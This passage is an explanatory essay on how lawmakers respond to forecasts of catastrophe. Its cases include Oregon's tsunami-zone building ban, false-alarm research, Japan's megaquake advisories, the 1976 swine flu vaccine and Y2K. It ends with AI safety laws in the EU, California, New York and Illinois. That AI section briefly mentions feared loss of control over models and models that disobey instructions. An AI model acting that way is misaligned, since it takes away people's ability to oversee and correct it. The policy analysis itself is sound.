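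Oregon's coast faces the Cascadia subduction zone, a plate boundary like the one off Tokai. The zone's last great earthquake struck in 1700, before the region had written records, and geologists found the evidence only in the 1980s. A common estimate puts the chance that the whole zone will rupture in the next 50 years at about one in ten, and the chance that at least part of it will produce a great earthquake in that time at about one in three. A tsunami could reach some towns within 15 to 20 minutes.

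In 1995 Oregon's legislature barred most new schools, hospitals, and fire and police stations from the area that a tsunami from a Cascadia earthquake would flood. The law was driven almost entirely by a warning, since its measures fit the forecast and no Cascadia earthquake had harmed anyone then alive. But Oregonians knew that tsunamis could kill, because one from Alaska had drowned four children on an Oregon beach in 1964.

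The legislature repealed the ban in 2019 with support from both parties, and Governor Kate Brown signed the bill. Coastal legislators argued that some towns had almost no suitable land outside the zone, and that firefighters and police needed to be near the people they served day to day. They also feared that the ban would discourage development and leave communities using older, weaker buildings. A new building in the zone might save lives if it was strong and tall enough for people to take refuge on the roof. Oregon State University was already constructing one in Newport, with room for more than 900 people.

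Opponents, including earthquake scientists, answered that a fire station destroyed by a tsunami can't help anyone after an earthquake, and that a town will use a new school for 50 years or more. The old law already allowed exceptions for fire and police stations that needed a particular location, and for schools that had no other site in their district.

The case for a ban differs somewhat between schools and fire stations. Children are in class for roughly 14% of the hours in a year. If the chance of a full rupture in 50 years is 10%, the chance that one strikes during class hours is about 1.4%. That is small, but a single school could lose hundreds of children. A fire station is at risk day and night, and its loss would matter most in the hours after the tsunami. But it also responds to heart attacks and house fires every week, and moving it farther from the town would slow those responses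 immediately.

Fading attention only partly explains the repeal. A 2015 article in *The New Yorker* had made Cascadia nationally famous, and far more people probably knew about the hazard in 2019 than in 1995. Repealing the ban took a bill and majorities in both chambers, so neglect alone would have left it in force. The ban burdened a few coastal towns, which had good reason to keep pressing for a change, while its benefits would appear only after an earthquake, and many would go to children not yet born.

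Cities and counties can still set their own limits on building in the tsunami zone after the repeal, and several on the coast have done so. In the coastal town of Seaside, most of the public schools stood in the zone. In 2013, voters rejected a $128.8 million plan to move them. Three years later, they approved borrowing $99.7 million for a cheaper plan, and the district moved its students to a new campus in the hills.

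## Does a false alarm weaken the next warning?

A warning becomes a false alarm when the event does not occur in the period people expected. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people then respond less to the next warning. It is reasonable to believe a warning somewhat less after a quiet period, because the quiet is evidence about the hazard. How much less depends on what the forecaster claimed.

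### What a quiet decade should teach

Suppose a legislator thinks the annual chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Ten years then pass without one.

1. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349.
2. If the yearly chance is 1%, the probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.
3. Multiplying each by the starting belief of 0.5 gives 0.174 and 0.452, which add up to 0.627 before rounding.
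4. The first view's share of that total is 0.174 ÷ 0.627, or about 28%.

The legislator's belief in the more alarming view should therefore fall from 50% to 28%. The estimated yearly chance, averaged over both views, falls from 5.5% to about 3.5%. That justifies somewhat less concern, but dismissing the alarming view as nonsense after ten years would be a large overreaction. Even after 20 quiet years, the legislator should give it a 13% chance of being right.

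A quiet year is stronger evidence against a dated prediction, which puts most of its probability into a short period. Suppose the first view had instead put the chance of the event at 90% in one particular year. If that year is quiet, belief in this view should fall from 50% to about 9%. With a 10% chance each year, the same fall would take 24 quiet years.

A failed forecast of a date is much weaker evidence about the hazard itself. In 1990 the business consultant Iben Browning gave roughly even odds of a damaging earthquake on the New Madrid fault, in the central United States, within a couple of days of December 3. Many schools closed, but no damaging earthquake came. The failure was fair evidence against his method but almost none about the danger from the fault, which had produced great earthquakes in 1811 and 1812.

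### Electric shocks, tornadoes and icy roads

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, studied the effect of false alarms in the laboratory and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, canceled it, and then threatened them with another. Measurements such as heart rate showed less fear the second time. But the volunteers could do nothing to protect themselves, so the experiments measured their fear but not whether they would take precautions. The volunteers also had good reason to doubt an experimenter who had just failed to carry out a threat.

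The strongest evidence from real disasters is in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009). About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies by place. Simmons and Sutter compared local false-alarm rates with tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other influences on casualties. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

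Casualties are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter, and later surveys conflict. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, though respondents had little idea what their county's false-alarm rate was. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in total in the southeastern states and found that the county rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they would take shelter.

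People misjudge the false alarm rate so badly that it is hard to see how it could change their behavior. They might be reacting to a few warnings they remember, or places with many false alarms might differ in ways the studies did not measure. Simmons and Sutter's estimate is large enough to take seriously, but the surveys are a reason not to assume that every false alarm leads to deaths.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that a false alarm for one hurricane had little influence on what people did about the next, even though evacuating is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement. They surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas, where officials had ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, Bertha and then Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, so the orders in South Carolina looked unnecessary afterwards. Residents made their own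 assessments, relying more on forecasts in the media than on the governor.

In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads unsalted brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer recommended when to salt, and it gave some participants many more false alarms than others. Those with the most false alarms trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more. They made better decisions and were more likely to follow the advice, probably because a night without ice after a 30% forecast doesn't look like a mistake.

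These people all received warnings often or could expect another one soon. Most people will hear only a handful of warnings about a pandemic or a great earthquake in their lives, too few to get a sense of how often such warnings are false.

### Luck that looks like safety

Sometimes the predicted event occurs but spares the people who were warned. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin (2011) asked participants whether they would buy flood insurance for a house at risk from hurricanes. Those who learned that earlier storms had left the house undamaged were less likely to buy insurance. In a second study, people with this kind of history were also less willing to evacuate, even when told the probability of damage. People who knew a lot about natural disasters made the same mistake about insurance.

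An undamaged house can be evidence that it is well built or well placed, but that conclusion is a mistake when the house escaped by luck, for example because the storm turned away. The same three researchers showed in 2012 that a near miss made participants more careful if they learned that a disaster had almost happened, for example that a tree had crushed a neighbor's empty car.

This may help explain why Congress prepared for a pandemic after bird flu killed people in Asia but did not tighten the rules on derivatives after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management.

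### Japan's first megaquake advisory

On August 8, 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake at the western end of the Nankai Trough, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued the first advisory under the system that had replaced the Tokai alarm. People hurried to stock up on food even around Tokyo, outside the area at risk, and some coastal towns closed their beaches, according to ABC News' *Japan ends 'megaquake' special caution week after finding no immediate risk*. No great earthquake came, and the government ended the alert after a week. The seismologist Manabu Hashimoto told The Japan Times that regular warnings about such unlikely events could make people complacent.

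Ryu Ohtani and Yoshinari Hayashi surveyed people about the advisory system in July 2023 and put many of the same questions to a new sample in 2024, a few days after the alert ended. In *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, they analyzed 2,800 answers from seven prefectures. In 2023, more than 60% of respondents thought that an advisory meant at least a 50% chance of a great earthquake within a week. In 2024, only about 30% said they had thought so when they heard the news. Ohtani and Hayashi point out that the official figure was about 0.4%.

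Such a large fall brought people closer to the truth, even though it looks like the cry-wolf effect. A person who had believed in a 50% chance was right to revise that estimate after a dated prediction failed. Memory may account for part of the change, because people who know that nothing happened tend to forget how worried they were. A University of Tokyo survey during the alert found that three in four people in the affected region expected an earthquake of some size.

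People's plans for the next warning are more worrying. For most precautions, such as securing furniture or sleeping in a safer part of the house, fewer people than in 2023 said they would take them, at every probability Ohtani and Hayashi asked about. However, more said they would check their emergency supplies, and fewer said they would do nothing if the chance was low. Plans are also a poor guide to behavior. In 2023 nearly 60% said they would check their emergency bags if the chance of an earthquake were 80%. Only about 25% did so in 2024, though the true chance was far smaller.

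About 54% of respondents had never felt a heightened sense of danger or had stopped feeling it within three days, while 15% still felt it when surveyed. But the share who kept drinking water for emergencies was 12 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and the share who kept food was 10 points higher. A deadly earthquake on the Noto Peninsula in January 2024 may have caused some of this increase.

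The August 2024 Nankai Trough earthquake advisory mostly prompted action from people who had already prepared. Shinya Yasumoto's *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題* (2026) reports a survey of 9,399 people three months later. In the official risk area, 68% of those who had already secured most of their furniture checked it again, while only 3.5% of those who had secured none did anything about it. The cost to tourism was clearer, as 36% of people with travel plans that week changed or canceled them.

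### The second and third advisories

A separate advisory system covers the ocean trenches off Hokkaido and the northeastern Sanriku coast. The government created it because a magnitude 7.3 earthquake had struck two days before the March 2011 disaster. The Meteorological Agency issued advisories there in December 2025 and April 2026, and no megaquake followed either one. In April, officials put the chance of a megaquake in the following week at 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times, according to the Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026).

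By the method used above, these quiet weeks should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose a resident is undecided between the official 1% and a skeptic's view that the advisory means nothing and the chance is still 0.1%. One quiet week lowers the resident's confidence in the official figure from 50% to 49.8%. Lowering it to 33% would take about 77 advisories in a row without a megaquake.

The Cabinet Office surveyed 3,500 residents after the first of these advisories and 3,800 after the second. The table combines figures from its March and June 2026 reports.

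| | After December 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who had heard of the advisory | 77% | 87% |
| Residents who stocked or checked food and water | 24% | 22% |
| Residents who checked a tsunami hazard map | 18% | 15% |
| Residents with no preparations who did nothing | 35% | 35% |
| Municipalities that checked emergency stocks | 51% | 45% |

The declines among residents are small, so they are at most a weak sign of a cry-wolf effect after one false alarm. Stocking up in December doesn't seem to explain them, since the share who said they did nothing because they were already prepared fell slightly, from 22% in December to 20% in April. The larger problem is that few people did much the first time. Tohoku University surveyed 12,754 residents about three special precautions for the week after the December advisory, such as sleeping ready to evacuate (Sato, Shinka and Imamura,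 2026). Depending on the precaution, 58% to 66% had not taken it at all, and only 2% to 4% had taken it every day.

Local officials are closer to legislators than householders are, and their response may be weakening. After the Nankai Trough advisory of 2024, 62% of municipalities there had checked their stocks, compared with 51% in the northeast after the December advisory and 45% after the one in April. But the 62% comes from different towns, and a town that checked its stocks in December had less reason to do so in April. A third of the northeastern authorities did nothing between the two advisories to explain the system to residents, mostly because they saw no need. The Cabinet Office urged them to regard the December advisory as a practice swing (*suburi*), a play on *karaburi*, the Japanese word for a swing and a miss, which also means a false alarm.

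In Rikuzentakata, which the 2011 tsunami devastated, 31% of respondents took no action in April, but 90% wanted the advisories to continue. A city official expects people to get used to the advisories, and is waiting to see whether that means routinely checking their preparations or doing nothing (菅野 (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*).

On October 16, 2026, Japan had a false alarm of a different kind. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026) explains that the system that alerts phones seconds before strong shaking sent a warning to an area from Hokkaido to central Japan because it had estimated an earthquake's magnitude at 9.9. Xinhua's *Japan's weather agency cancels wide-area earthquake warning minutes after issuing it* (2026) reports that the agency canceled the warning about eight minutes later. Losing some trust after this would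 be more reasonable than after an advisory that isn't followed by an earthquake, because the magnitude estimate was wrong, whereas an event given a 1% chance should fail to happen 99 times in 100.

### Swine flu, 1976

Congress has had false alarms too. The best known began in early 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. A recruit died of influenza, and laboratory tests found a virus similar to the one scientists associated with the 1918 pandemic. Further tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it, but nobody found it spreading outside the base.

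In March David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. President Gerald Ford announced the program on March 24 after meeting a group of experts, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. Congress appropriated $135 million within about three weeks. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the program for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but that the president had not received any such figure.

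The appropriation meets the four conditions for a warning-driven measure well, since the outbreak at Fort Dix was at most a near miss. But insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers against lawsuits, the manufacturers would not release the vaccine without cover, and Congress was reluctant to help them. Then, in early August, an unexplained pneumonia killed more than two dozen people connected with an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Tests soon ruled out swine flu, and scientists later named the illness Legionnaires' disease, but the scare had revived a bill making the federal government the defendant in any claim for injury from the vaccine. Ford signed it on August 12.

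Vaccinations began on October 1. Within two weeks, three elderly people had died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and several states stopped giving the vaccine. The deaths were probably a coincidence. About 15 in every 100,000 Americans over 65 died each day, so some were certain to die soon after vaccination in a program that reached millions of them. Most states resumed, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks.

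In November doctors in Minnesota reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill, in a man who had recently had the vaccine. More reports followed, and the government suspended the program on December 16. A later CDC study counted 532 cases among people who had recently been vaccinated and estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one case per 100,000 recipients. That would have been a small risk during a pandemic, but there wasn't one. The government eventually paid roughly $90 million on about 4,000 claims, and the new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

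Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. By the summer Sabin and some others wanted to store it until the virus reappeared. The choice depended on how likely a pandemic was, which can be illustrated with rough, mostly invented numbers. Suppose that in a pandemic, vaccinating people in advance would save 100,000 lives, and releasing stored vaccine would still save 80,000 of them. Vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, if one patient in 20 died, 100 deaths.

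With a 2% chance of a pandemic, vaccinating at once saves an expected 1,900 lives after subtracting those deaths, and storing the vaccine saves about 1,600. With a 0.2% chance, vaccinating at once saves 100 and storage saves 160. Storage becomes the better choice below about 0.5%. Nobody knew the risk of paralysis in advance. But the virus had not appeared during the southern hemisphere's winter, so a pandemic was less likely in October than in March, and the program had no point at which officials were supposed to reconsider it.

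Later laws suggest that Congress learned mainly about liability from the 1976 false alarm. After a newer wave of lawsuits, it set up a compensation program in 1986 for children injured by routine vaccines, and in 2005 it protected the makers of emergency vaccines in the bird flu law described earlier. The false alarm also didn't stop Congress from funding the response to bird flu generously. But 29 years had passed, and few of the members who voted in 2005 had served in 1976. Nobody can tell how Congress would have treated another influenza warning in 1978, two years after the false alarm.

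### The year 2000 bug

The warning Congress received about the year 2000 problem (Y2K) came with an exact date. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid credit card. Specialists had known this for decades, but few companies acted before the 1990s. Peter de Jager's 1993 article *Doomsday 2000*, in the trade magazine Computerworld, brought the problem wider attention.

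Congress began to hold hearings in 1996, and Representative Stephen Horn gave federal agencies public grades for their progress. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for repairs, in the same spending bill that barred Brooksley Born's agency from issuing rules on swaps. It also passed two laws specifically about the bug:

- The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 let companies share what they knew about the problem with less fear that somebody would use their statements against them in court. It also gave them limited protection from antitrust law.
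- The Y2K Act of 1999 restricted lawsuits over failures that occurred before 2003. A customer generally had to give notice and allow up to 90 days for a response and repairs before suing. The act also limited punitive damages against small businesses.

A forecast prompted both laws, without any earlier disaster. The second law fits the forecast less well, because limiting lawsuits doesn't repair computers. Supporters argued that companies would repair their systems sooner if they weren't preparing for lawsuits, and cited estimates that litigation could cost as much as $1 trillion. Business groups had wanted to restrict lawsuits generally for years, and the bug also gave them a new argument for doing so. The warnings about swine flu and bird flu led to similar protection for companies.

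The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on the Y2K computer problem, and the Commerce Department estimated the national total at about $100 billion. January 1, 2000, then passed with few serious failures. The Pentagon temporarily could not process data from some spy satellites, and a few other systems showed the wrong date. One of the more serious failures, discovered later, was in northern England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the risk of Down syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

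A Senate committee called the quiet day a crisis averted, while skeptics said there had never been a crisis. The quiet day could not settle the argument, because both sides had reason to expect it. Suppose the chance of a quiet day was 95% if the danger was real and the repairs were good, and 99% if the danger was always small. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then lower their belief in the danger only from 50% to 49%. This is why preventing a computer failure or an epidemic gets so little credit.

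Computers that nobody had repaired offered a much better test. Suppose they had only a 20% chance of avoiding serious trouble if the danger was real. If they did avoid it, belief in the danger should fall from 50% to 17%. The economist John Quiggin used this kind of comparison in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Countries that had started late and spent little, such as Italy and Russia, had few serious problems, and so did the many small businesses and schools in the United States that had done almost nothing. He concluded that it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

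Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old custom-built programs, and that everyone who bought updated software benefited from repairs others had paid for. A school could also wait a day for a repair much more safely than a bank or an air traffic control center could. Programmers had found and corrected many real date errors in testing. The evidence fits the view that repairs to large, essential systems prevented serious trouble and that much of the checking elsewhere was unnecessary, but it can't show how the $100 billion divides between the two.

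The outcome did not discredit the legislation. In 2002 Congress adopted an idea that grew out of the 1998 act, protecting companies that gave the government confidential information about threats to essential services.

### From householders to lawmakers

Most research on false alarms concerns members of the public who must decide quickly whether to take shelter or leave home. Legislators have months to find out what a forecaster claimed. They also hear too few warnings about any one hazard for the tornado studies to apply to them directly. The findings on near misses probably apply better to legislators, because Dillon and colleagues found the same mistake among people with a special interest in disasters.

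Lawmakers also have reason to be cautious because they can be blamed for a false alarm. A householder who evacuates needlessly loses a weekend, but Sencer lost his job and Ford's program became a standard example of government failure. Opponents of the next program can cite such a failure even after the legislature's members have changed. Blame may affect the officials who advise legislators more than the legislators themselves, and those officials could respond by making their forecasts vaguer and therefore harder to test.

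The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's experiment overlooked precision. If legislators overlook probabilities in the same way, they will treat a 1% warning as a prediction that the catastrophe will happen, and they will think the warning was wrong when the year passes without one. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that stating the probability in each warning would help, although their participants had many nights to learn what the numbers meant.

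## Which AI laws have followed from warnings of catastrophe?

By December 2026, several governments, including the European Union and three American states, had passed laws meant partly to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, although no such catastrophe had happened. Of these laws, California's 2025 law most plausibly resulted from warnings, but it is much weaker than the bill the state's governor had vetoed a year earlier. New York's governor had her state's bill weakened in a similar way. The state laws mostly require disclosure. Companies must publish safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents.

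Two public warnings in 2023 drew much of the political attention to catastrophic risks from AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the labs carried on. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

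The statement gave no probability or date, so legislators had no figure to compare with the cost of a law. It did a great deal for what Kingdon calls the problem stream, but very little for the policy stream, because it proposed no measure.

### An assessment of every catastrophe at once

Congress had passed a law on catastrophic risk before either warning. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate shifts and emerging technologies, according to PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*. An article in Breaking Defense argued for the act on the grounds that separate agencies handled each threat and nobody had ever assessed them all together. Its text became law as part of the annual defense bill, much as the derivatives provisions had passed inside spending bills.

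The Senate bill's stated purpose was to establish an interagency committee (Congress Docket, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022). The enacted version instead required the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment with other agencies (U.S. Code, *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*). They asked a research center run by RAND to do it (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. It covered six hazards, including AI, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising.

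The act sets no numerical threshold for a catastrophe and imposes no duties or penalties on AI developers. It fits the four-part test poorly. No new forecast explains why it passed in 2022, and COVID-19 had just killed more than a million Americans, so its pandemic provisions fail the second condition. The AI provisions meet that condition, but AI was one item on a long list. Like the asteroid workshops of 1990, the act was an inexpensive way to learn more about a danger, and nobody had much reason to oppose it.

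### Europe's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal about particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022, governments started adding general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Negotiators did not agree on special duties for the most powerful of these models until December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release and several months after the two public warnings.

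The act calls the danger "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society from the most capable models. Its introductory text mentions major accidents, help with chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it doesn't specify a number of deaths or amount of damage.

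Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is greater.

Warnings of catastrophe plausibly led to this part of the act, because its text names the forecast harms, its duties address them, and no comparable disaster had occurred. The timing makes this less certain, since ChatGPT also raised worries about copyright and misinformation, and some rules for general-purpose models would probably have followed without any talk of catastrophe. However, the tier for systemic risk survived a serious challenge in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed letting companies that build general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

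South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The law is largely meant to promote the AI industry, so the case that it followed from warnings of catastrophe is weaker.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", mainly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. These harms might come from a weapon that an AI model helped someone build, a cyberattack on essential services, or crimes a model committed with little human oversight.

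The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as recorded in AGORA, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also regulated computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The 10²⁶ figure came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

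The evidence for the bill was expert opinion about what future models might do. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, and in June 2024 a California State Assembly committee's analysis quoted a warning letter from AI company employees. Ghaffary (2024) reported that the other side included OpenAI, the startup investor Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, all of which had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

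The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener made several concessions to industry, including dropping a proposed regulatory division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9, by Bustamante's count. Most warnings don't lead to a bill that passes the legislature, but this one did, even though the event it described had never happened.

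Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He accepted the central claim of its supporters, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the design:

- The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public a false sense of security.
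- It ignored whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

He also noted that California was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

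### What California gave up

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53. In the meantime, a group of experts the governor had convened had published recommendations, and the bill tried to put them into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The table compares the final versions of the two bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
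|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety protocol, protection against theft, and a way to shut the model down | No separate duties |
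| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer publishes a report by the release date |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
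| Large computing clusters | Operators must know their customers and be able to cut off training | No duties |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing emergency services office receives reports |
| Employees who raise concerns | Protected | Protected |

The largest loss from SB 1047 was its proposed ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as described in the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety plan and can owe a penalty for breaking it or making misleading statements about it, but no official can order the developer to strengthen a weak plan. By contrast, the ozone clause of 1977 required the head of the EPA to regulate once he reasonably expected harm.

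The maximum penalties in SB 53 are also much lower than those in SB 1047. A company just large enough for SB 53's main duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum penalty for one violation is less than that. Based on percentages given by the law firm Pillsbury, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $10 million, about a week's revenue, if that company had spent $100 million on computing to train a model. The gap is smaller for paperwork failures, because SB 1047 reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

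Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself before passing it. An earlier version, described in another California State Assembly analysis, included outside audits from 2030, but the final law has none. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A late change strengthened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from harm to more than 100 people to harm to more than 50.

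AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts loss of control over a model, or theft of one, as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have covered a critical failure of a developer's controls that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. Leaving out near misses matters because reports of them may be the only early evidence about a rare event.

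Newsom's stated reasons explain these differences poorly. SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold as the vetoed bill to select models, regardless of how people use them. It does address the complaint that fixed thresholds become outdated, by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year. Otherwise, the bills differ mainly in how much they would have cost developers, which suggests that cost mattered more to Newsom's decision than he acknowledged in his veto message.

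SB 53 meets the conditions for a warning-driven law well. In its findings, the Legislature cites concern that advanced AI could cause catastrophe through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. It refers to the expert report and hearing testimony, and names no past disaster. The law followed the report by about three months. But both chambers had passed a stronger bill before the report existed, so the report explains the governor's signature better than the legislators' votes. The law also matches the warnings only partly, because it covers the predicted harms but mostly requires companies to describe them.

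### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. The original version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She objected that the original imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

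The final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, dropped the release ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses California's thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* identifies one important difference from California's law, a requirement that companies report incidents within 72 hours. The act also lets a new office in New York's financial regulator write rules, so officials can strengthen the requirements without a new vote.

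The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a way to make companies keep safety promises they had already made. This argument rests on the companies' own forecasts, and no AI disaster preceded the bill. The act therefore passes the test about as well as SB 53 does, though its timing is harder to connect with any one warning.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which has the same thresholds and fines like New York's. It also requires audits, which California had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and must publish a summary of the findings, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

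Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois act, argued that the harms were no longer theoretical. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), he cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility that involved AI, and Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous a cyberweapon to release. The shooting was a disaster for its victims, but none of the three reached the scale of catastrophe in the law, so they are closer to near misses for its purposes. The act therefore belongs with laws that followed both a forecast and a near miss.

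Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that Anthropic supported the bill and that OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar efforts. OpenAI called the result a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the national standard. The three states have about 20% of the US population but, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of the AI market. Large companies probably found the third law easy to accept because it largely copied two they already had to obey. DuPont had similarly come to prefer common limits on CFCs once it expected to face limits anyway.

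### Is it right to act before the harm?

In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired on behalf of 30 governments, described an "evidence dilemma". AI may develop so quickly that a danger appears before researchers have good evidence of it. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, they may have no time to protect anyone. To make this dilemma easier to manage, the report suggested systems that give early warning of new risks and rules that require developers to show evidence of safety before release.

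The California expert report, published that June, argued that good policy can rest on prediction as well as observed harm. It gave the example of a nuclear weapon, which people can know would do great damage without watching one explode. It also cited tobacco companies, which knew about the harm of smoking while denying it in public, to show why governments need a right to see what developers know. The report recommended transparency, outside assessment, protection for employees who speak out, and incident reporting.

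Comparing AI to tobacco makes a stronger case for a disclosure law than comparing it to nuclear weapons makes for stricter measures. Physicists could calculate the effects of a bomb, and the chemists who forecast ozone loss could measure the reactions in a laboratory. AI researchers can test whether a model helps with a dangerous task or disobeys instructions, but they have no accepted theory for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the results.

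In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI rest on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate probabilities from similar past events, and astronomers can use a tested theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no such theory, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of these estimates, but they did not object to measures that would be useful whatever the true risk.

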